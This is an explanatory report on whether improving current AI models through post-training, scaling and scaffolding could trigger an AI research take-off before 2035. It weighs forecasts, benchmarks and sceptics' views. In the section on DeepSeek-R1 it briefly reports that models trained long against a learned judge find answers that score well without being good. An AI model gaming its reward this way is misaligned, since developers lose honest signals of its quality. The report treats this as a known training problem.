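# Could fine-tuning today's AI lead to a take-off before 2035?

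## What a take-off is and what counts as fine-tuning current technology

A take-off is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research, so that years of advances take months or less. Some forecasters expect one to begin before 2035. They point out that companies already have AI systems that write code and run experiments, and argue that with more of the same kind of improvement, such systems could do most of the work of building their successors. Some researchers doubt this because they think today's AI lacks something basic that nobody yet knows how to supply. Others accept that AI will automate much of the research and speed up progress, but not by enough to cause a take-off.

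The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because people often mean different things by "take-off" or "current technology".

### Take-off and its neighbours

Whether AI progress counts as a take-off depends on both its pace and its cause. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the older name "intelligence explosion" and contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years. Their group includes academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

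AI can make progress very fast without causing a take-off. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). A take-off would also be driven by AI, but it would be faster than this doubling. At ten times the earlier pace, a year of advances would take about five weeks, and almost everyone would call that a take-off. There is no agreed point between a twofold and a tenfold speed-up at which a take-off begins.

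Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability, roughly that of an AI that can do almost everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly abandoned the term for narrower milestones. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Either AGI or a take-off could happen without the other. AI might match people at most tasks while each further improvement became so much harder to find that progress stayed steady. Or AI might take over AI research while still doing badly at other professions, which is plausible because AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success.

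"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world. In a 2020 forecasting report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defined it as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Such an impact depends on how fast firms adopt AI, what regulators allow and how long factories take to build. A take-off in capabilities could be well under way inside one company before it showed up in economic statistics. AI could also transform the economy over several decades without a take-off.

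In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists still more events that people have in mind when they talk about AI "timelines". They include an AI system gaining some particular ability, AI running AI research without humans, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. AI running AI research without humans comes closest to a take-off, but whether it counts as one would depend on how fast the research then went.

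Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Anthropic had not reached that standard in late 2026. METR found that human researchers there stayed in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. In the broader sense, which includes such assistance, recursive self-improvement was already happening. This report uses the broader sense from here on, adding "assisted" or "fully autonomous" where the difference matters. Chip design already had similar feedback, as Chan and colleagues note, because better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation the current generation could do.

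### From Good to the dispute over speed

The idea of a take-off is much older than current AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea behind the later and better-known phrase "technological singularity". Good welcomed the prospect, and his opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

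Good also thought that to design the first ultraintelligent machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. As a step towards that, he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning. So he believed in an intelligence explosion, but also that a new insight had to come first. These beliefs are compatible, although the current dispute presents them as opposing positions.

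Later writers disagreed about how fast a take-off would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, turned Good's paragraph into a question about growth rates by asking how much additional thinking power a mind gets back when it invests thinking in its own improvement. He argued for a fast take-off, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow one in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of about 3% a year, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow take-off would be faster than any growth in economic history.

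A take-off's speed is also separate from its timing. Someone can expect a gradual take-off that begins next year or an abrupt one in 2070. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano himself, in talks in November 2026, predicted very rapid progress very soon.

### How developers make a current model

The models at issue are large neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with pre-training, in which they split a very large amount of text into small pieces called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability of p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns a good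 deal of grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more.

After pre-training, a network can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers and tasks with worked solutions, often from human experts. The error measure can stay the same as in pre-training, but the dataset is far smaller and more carefully chosen.

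The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model has no answer to copy. It makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The score may reflect which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Chan and colleagues write that AI progress used to rely heavily on internet text and expert demonstrations, and that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come to rely on automatically checked attempts together with artificially generated data. "Post-training" means all training after pre-training, including both training on examples and reinforcement learning.

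Developers can get more out of a finished model without changing its weights. They can give it tools, such as a web browser or a computer on which to run code, and they can write scaffolding, which is ordinary software that passes the results back to the model and keeps it working through many steps. An AI "agent" is usually a model with such scaffolding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) describes demonstrations in which models completed very large programming tasks with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding. These demonstrations were limited to tasks whose results people could check easily and cheaply.

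Developers can also use extra computation when the model answers a question. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or makes several attempts and keeps the best. This works especially well after reinforcement learning, because that training rewards chains of reasoning that end in correct answers.

Developers can repeat some stages more quickly than others, and a take-off would depend on that speed. If every improvement required months of pre-training, even a brilliant automated researcher would spend much of its time waiting. But developers can post-train an existing model repeatedly during those months. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around the delay and say it is unclear how much it helps.

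### A ladder of changes

"Fine-tuning" in the question therefore has to mean much more than one training stage. The changes that developers can make to a model run from trivial to fundamental:

1. A small fine-tune. A firm trains an existing model on a few thousand of its own customer-service replies, so that it answers in the house style.
2. Large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, in this way from V3, a model it had already pre-trained.
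3. A bigger model of the same kind. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion weights where GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and the design was nearly the same.
4. A modified architecture. In a "mixture of experts" only some parts of the network work on each token, which makes a large model much cheaper to run. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them at a time.
5. A new learning method. A common candidate is continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from its own work after release, as an employee does, where today's models mostly keep fixed weights until the next round of training.

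Whether current technology is enough for a take-off depends on what counts as current technology. If the phrase covers only small fine-tunes, the answer is almost certainly no. If it covers everything short of a new learning method, it includes most of what companies did to get from GPT-3 to the models of 2026, and there is a serious case that it is enough. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every invention of the next eight years and still disagree about whether current technology had been enough.

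This has in effect happened already. Suppose that in 2022 a sceptic had said that language models would never handle long chains of reasoning without something new, and an optimist had replied that known methods would be enough. When large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards arrived, both could have claimed to be right, the sceptic by calling it the missing ingredient and the optimist by saying that reinforcement learning was decades old and companies had merely applied it to existing models.

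The line between fine-tuning and a new insight needs to be set in advance. In this report, fine-tuning current technology means improving the kinds of model that exist in late 2026 through post-training at any scale, tools and scaffolding, longer reasoning, or scaling in known ways. It also includes changes to the architecture that keep the basic method. A new insight is a change of basic method that nobody could reach by tuning or scaling known methods.

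Some changes in architecture are hard to classify. A mixture of experts counts as current technology. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, would have counted as a new insight when it appeared in 2017, because no amount of tuning would have turned the recurrent networks of the time into transformers. An equally different replacement for the transformer would also count as a new insight. Continual learning would count as current technology if companies achieved it by fine-tuning a model every night on the previous day's work, but not if it required a different way of storing what a model learns. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names continual learning and data efficiency (learning from few examples) as the two limits of current models that seem especially plausible to him. He also thinks it plausible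 that human-level performance in both is only a few years off.

AI might find the new insight itself. Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms in AI" among the advances that research on software can yield, and automated researchers would be doing that research. Current technology might then be enough to start a take-off but not to complete it. The question here is whether fine-tuning current technology can bring AI to the point where its own research sets off the acceleration.

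### Milestones and measures

Forecasters seldom predict a take-off directly. They predict milestones, and two from the AI Futures Project come up again and again.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, once a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The technical definition is based on "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A SAR would have as much research taste as a project whose human researchers were all as good as the best one. The definition does not measure how fast progress goes afterwards. It is also hard for outsiders to tell when a SAR exists, because that depends on a choice no company has to make.

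Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. For modelling purposes, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were introduced today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These descriptions are not quite equivalent, because doing a job adequately is easier than matching or beating the best person at it. TED-AI does not cover physical work. Its link to SAR is weak, since the group calls its own step from research ability to general ability "very rough".

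The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score per model. Epoch models the expected result on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates C, D and s together from the available results, so it can compare models that have no test in common. The unit is arbitrary, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points gained per year, not twice the ability.

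Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks for agents, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Neither index captures work whose quality is hard to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the AECI measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

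METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from snippets of software work that take a person one to thirty seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make headway in eight hours. METR uses the time a human expert needs as a proxy for difficulty, which puts very different tests on a single scale. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

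A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The time horizon also doesn't show how far a model is from replacing a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

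A take-off counts as "before 2035" if it starts by the end of 2034. A forecast of SAR for 2033 is not by itself a forecast of such a take-off, because in the AI Futures Project's simulations, what follows SAR ranges from superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power arrives.

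## The case that incremental improvement is enough

People who expect current technology to start a take-off don't usually think that today's models need only a little tuning before they can run an AI company. They think that ordinary improvement will make AI good enough at one job, AI research, and that automated researchers will then supply whatever else a take-off requires. Their argument has five premises:

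1. Known methods keep making models more capable. Bigger training runs, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools have all brought large gains, and none of them has clearly run out.
2. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and a computer can check many of the results. Current training methods work best on exactly this kind of task.
3. AI will therefore take over AI research before it can do every other job.
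4. A company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it has one, so each improvement speeds up the search for the next.
5. If current AI lacks some basic insight, the automated researchers can find it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If computers can check most of the work that matters in AI research, then training on checkable tasks should eventually produce AI systems that can do this research, and those systems could look for anything still missing. But the work that matters most might be deciding which idea deserves six months and a large share of a company's computers, and nobody can check such a decision quickly. Training on tasks that can be checked quickly might then produce superb programmers that still need people to tell them what to build.

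Given premise 5, the argument could hold even if sceptics are right that language models lack something basic and that insights of that size come along once in a decade or so. A defender can reply that a few thousand human researchers take a decade to find such an insight, while millions of automated ones might need a year. To rebut this, the sceptic has to show that AI can't do AI research without the missing insight, or that more researchers wouldn't find it much sooner.

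### What the reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are the best precedent for the argument. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek trained its own.

DeepSeek's engineers applied reinforcement learning to their pre-trained V3 model, using questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model kept its architecture and still produced text one token at a time. For R1-Zero, an experimental version, they skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples of good answers.

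The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program rewarded correct answers and gave a further reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The algorithm gave each answer a score of (R − m)/s, where R is that answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within a limit on how far a single update can change the model.

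If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores higher than the rest and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only brings out existing ones.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew much longer. It began to check its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of how to do so at this stage.

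DeepSeek's R1 is strong evidence that this method works on tasks a program can check, but much weaker evidence that it works on others. For the reasoning tasks, DeepSeek chose not to use a learned judge (a second neural network that predicts how good an answer is), because models trained against such a judge for long enough find answers that score well without being good. The finished R1 also had to write well and be helpful, which no program could check, so DeepSeek used learned judges for those qualities. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to more of the same problem.

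### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual classification tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to earlier results and compared its predictions with models' scores over the following six months.

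Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Those three were best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration.

This is good evidence for premise 1, since a change in post-training seems to have raised the rate of progress as well as its level. It isn't evidence that a take-off has begun, because people devised reasoning training, and a pair of straight lines represents a single change to a faster but steady pace. A feedback loop would keep increasing the pace. However, several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't rule out a loop.

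Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML V2, did not show acceleration, which weakens the argument because its subject is the closest of the four to AI research. Epoch suggests this is because companies have not trained models for its unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. If Epoch's explanation is right, models improve fastest at whatever companies train them to do, and AI companies have a strong incentive to train them to do AI research.

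### Gains measured in training compute

Post-training was already improving models considerably before the reasoning models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the gains from many techniques using a single measure, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement on a given test without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

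"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) expresses the gain from a technique as the multiple of training compute that would have improved the model equally. Most of the techniques it surveys had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the one most likely to be correct. This beat a model with 175 billion weights that gave its answers directly, for a gain of more than 26. Training the copy took about 0.05% of the compute used in the original training, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

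Another small example of recursive self-improvement, in the broad, assisted sense, involved a model that wrote coding puzzles and solutions. A program discarded the solutions that didn't work, and the model trained on the rest. The gain was above 22. In a separate experiment, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on all of them, and to 38.2% when a program first removed the wrong ones. The automatic check accounted for more than half of the improvement, which is encouraging for premise 2.

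These gains can't simply be multiplied together, and they may not carry over to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. A very large gain can also mean that bigger training runs hardly help on that test. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many standard language tests. Davidson's team suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. They also found that many techniques work better on larger models, so post-training supplements scaling rather than replacing it.

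Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to o1. Epoch estimated that GPT-4o, o1's probable starting point, would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1, based on how test scores rise with pre-training across OpenAI's models. Individual estimates for comparable pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the computation. By comparing versions of Anthropic's Claude, Epoch attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, which users pay for with every question.

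About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely improved results in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph.

On these tests, reasoning training plausibly produced a larger gain than the transformer did. Yet under this report's definitions, the transformer is a new insight, while reasoning training is fine-tuning of current technology. It is therefore hard to predict how much a change will add from how basic it is, and this is perhaps the best reason to take the incremental view seriously.

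Companies have acted on this idea. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch predicted, however, that GPT-6 would probably need more again.

### Why AI research might go first

Chan and colleagues give the fullest recent defence of premises 2 to 4 in their September 2026 paper. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that AI companies may automate their own research before most other jobs because the work is digital and measurable, because a company that did so would gain a large advantage over its rivals, and because AI companies have more data about how they work than about how anyone else does.

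Proponents also point to the growth in the AI research tasks that the best models can complete, from tasks that take a human expert seconds in 2023 to tasks that take hours or days now. In some settings AI predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. This result matters most for the argument because premise 2 looks weakest on judgement about what to try. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

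On the other side, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete. They add that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work faster. If the recent trend in METR's time horizons continued, AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues are right to call such extrapolations tentative, because a project of that length involves many decisions that no program can verify.

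Even where a check exists, it may take a lot of time and computing power. Suppose that an AI system proposes a more efficient way to train models. It can test the idea on a small model in an afternoon, but finding out conclusively whether the idea works on the company's largest model might take weeks and a large part of a data centre. Researchers can often extrapolate from small models to large ones, and how checkable AI research is depends on how well they can do this.

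### From automated research to a take-off

AI researchers can use improved software in their work almost immediately, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a take-off driven by software alone. A company could also use a new model internally long before selling it.

The automated workforce could be enormous. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an estimated range of 2 million to 200 million. This estimate depends on expert-level AI costing about as much to run as current models, which may be too optimistic, since reasoning models got part of their advantage by using many more tokens. But even a hundredth of the central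 estimate, or 200,000 researchers, would be far more than any AI company employs.

A large workforce isn't enough by itself, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists measure the returns to research as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three areas of AI. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

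The starting pace matters far less than the value of r. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a slower estimate from Epoch AI, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. With that estimate, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up in about two and a half years. The plausible range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and as low as 0.38 in one of them.

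The authors also discuss frictions that this calculation leaves out:

- **Computation for experiments.** If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause a take-off. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Checkable tasks can replace it in coding and mathematics, but perhaps not in biology, where feedback comes from slow laboratory work.
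- **Tasks that resist automation.** In theory, fast enough automation of the other tasks can outweigh them. There are no good data on which tasks these will be.
- **Slow steps.** Long training runs could hold up progress, however quickly AI has ideas.

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to a take-off and that existing evidence is consistent with it. They do not claim that a take-off is likely or estimate its probability. Their paper is therefore strong evidence against the view that a take-off is impossible, but it gives only modest support for expecting one by a particular year.

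### Whether AI could find the missing insight

Chan and colleagues cite o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of new paradigms in AI. But people, not AI, devised reasoning training, which fine-tunes models of an existing kind. These examples support the claim that known methods can achieve a lot, though they don't show that AI could invent something as different from today's models as the transformer was from its predecessors.

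A defender of premise 5 could reply that even fundamental insights are often easy to check once someone has had them. The transformer's inventors, for example, could show its value on standard translation tests. If AI can propose thousands of designs and test each one, it only needs to recognise a good result and doesn't need to be as inspired as those inventors were.

However, a small test might not reveal that a design is good. As Chan and colleagues mention in a different context, the transformer brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. An automated laboratory that tried thousands of designs on small models might have ranked the transformer as one minor improvement among many. More experiments at larger scale would help, but they would use up computation, which would be the automated researchers' scarcest resource.

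Premise 5 also fails if AI needs the missing insight to do research at all. Continual learning is a possible example. A human researcher who spends a year on a problem comes to understand it in a way that is hard to write down. If AI has to learn like this to run a long project, then the lack of continual learning would hinder AI's own efforts to invent it. But perhaps a model with fixed weights can manage with good notes and a fresh round of fine-tuning every few weeks. It could then work on inventing continual learning, and the flaw would be real but would not cause the delay the sceptic expects. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the limitations of current models get in the way of AI research, since hardly anyone denies that those limitations are serious.

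### Two routes to 2035

The argument doesn't require every current trend to continue. Its proponents usually have two routes in mind. One is scaling, in which companies keep adding computing power and using it more efficiently until a model is good enough. The other is automated research, in which AI that is already useful keeps progress going after scaling reaches limits on data, electricity or money.

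Each route could make up for problems with the other. If companies ran short of training data in 2029, automated researchers might find a way for models to learn more from less data. If automated research worked poorly at first, larger models might make better researchers. Combining current models with a different kind of system, such as software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, might also lead to a take-off without relying much on either route.

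But having several routes to an outcome makes it much more likely only if the routes can fail independently, and these two share some weak points. Both need investors to keep paying for data centres, and both need models that do well on messy, ill-defined work as well as on tests. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year. Companies can't afford that growth for much longer, so scaling has its best chance before about 2030.

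If automated research only offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries, progress would continue at roughly its present pace. That might be enough to produce transformative AI by 2035, but it would not be a take-off. Many arguments for "AI by 2035" require only this pace of progress, so they are not arguments for a take-off.

### The interests of company leaders

Some of the most confident statements of this view come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was close, perhaps two to three years away. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he also guessed in 2025 that better algorithms were making AI development about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could get 64 times as much out of the same computers after three years.

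Amodei has an obvious interest in such forecasts, because Anthropic has to persuade investors to pay for computers today based on what its models will do later. A less obvious bias is that people who thought powerful AI was near were more likely to start an AI company. Agreement among the heads of these companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who came to the subject for different reasons.

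But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Around the same time, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate from as much as ten years to between three and five. All three men had much the same financial interests a few months earlier, when they sounded more cautious. Since then, reasoning models had started to work, and the companies had seen those results before anyone else. Amodei has since called for the industry to slow down, which someone interested only in sales would be unlikely to do.

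There are similar ties within the research. Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of post-training, co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Some of its figures on automation come from an Anthropic report that Clark also co-wrote. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but they make outside checks, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, more valuable than another forecast from inside the industry.

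## The case that new insights are needed

Many prominent AI researchers think no amount of tuning will make today's language models as capable as a person, but they disagree about what the models lack. Yann LeCun thinks it is an understanding of the physical world. Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy point to the ability to learn from experience, Ilya Sutskever and François Chollet to the ability to learn from few examples, and Gary Marcus to reliability. If one of them is wrong, the others could still be right.

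These claims rest on a common view of how technology develops. Horses were the best personal transport until cars surpassed them, but cars didn't come from breeding better horses. On this view, language models might improve every few months without ever being able to replace a researcher, because AI that can do so will come from a different line of research.

Defenders of incremental improvement answer that small changes add up. In one public contest, programmers made a small language model train 15 times faster through 21 changes that covered almost every part of the process. But all 21 made the same kind of model faster to train, so they don't show that small changes can give a model an ability it lacks altogether.

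### Understanding the physical world

LeCun helped invent convolutional networks, the design that made modern image recognition possible. He left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models.

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report on one of his interviews, gives his calculation that a four-year-old has seen at least as much data as the largest models have read. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes.

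The calculation compares raw bytes, and most of a child's visual data repeats what the child saw a moment earlier. A physics textbook is tiny by comparison but condenses centuries of observation. People who are blind from birth receive none of this data, yet they reach human-level intelligence. So LeCun is right that text is not the only large source of data, but the calculation doesn't show that an AI researcher needs more than text.

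LeCun also argues that more tuning would not help. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of what changes between frames, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable anyway. His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). One network turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers, and another predicts the corresponding list for the hidden part. The training error is the distance between the predicted and actual lists, so the system can ignore details that nobody could predict. It could then plan by predicting the results of different actions. JEPA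 would be a new insight because it replaces token prediction with a different basic method.

LeCun made an earlier prediction about the limits of text in 2022, when he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he thought, although answering such a question is much easier than controlling a robot that has to clear a table.

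At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), LeCun said that nobody would ever reach human-level intelligence by training language models or by training on text alone. He therefore objects to current technology as well as to its reliance on text. Yet in early 2025 he thought that human-level AI was only several years away. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that he suggested AMI Labs might have no product for about five years. FutureSearch gives a 15% chance that a world model, the kind of system LeCun wants to build, will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028. LeCun also has a financial interest in his view, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion based on it.

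His position is compatible with a take-off. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI is good at language but that there are no fully self-driving cars, even though any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. But he also said that language models do well in programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, so a language model could design its successor even if it were useless at physical tasks.

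To close this gap, LeCun would have to show that good research ideas depend on physical intuition. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has made a similar argument. He thinks language models lack the creative leap of human genius, and that AI needs to build physical intuition in simulated environments before it writes equations or code. This is plausible for physics but less so for machine learning, where researchers can test ideas by running them on a computer.

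### Learning from experience

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn in the wrong way. Throughout its life, an animal pursues goals by acting on the world, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model mainly learns to imitate what people wrote, and it stops learning when its training ends. Sutton thinks an intelligent system needs to learn continually, with no separate training stage. He isn't especially pessimistic about timing; in talks in the mid-2010s, he gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

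The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more practical version of the argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He describes writing an essay with a language model. The model's first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and explains what was wrong. The model then starts to make good suggestions, but it loses everything it has learnt about his taste when the session ends. A human assistant would remember what they had learnt and do better the next day.

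Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once. When the student plays badly, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one. However good the instructions become, no student will learn to play this way. Developers can have a model summarise its sessions, but Patel doubts such notes can hold everything practice teaches. They can also fine-tune the model, but somebody has to turn every small lesson into a dataset or a task with a score. In June 2025 he thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

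*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) notes that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. It argues that a system that learnt like a person would pick up Excel at work, so companies that expected to have one soon would have little reason to pay for this. The inference is weaker than it looks, because training a model to use Excel pays off immediately, even for a company that expects something better in two years. And a take-off might require companies to build practice environments for only one profession, AI research.

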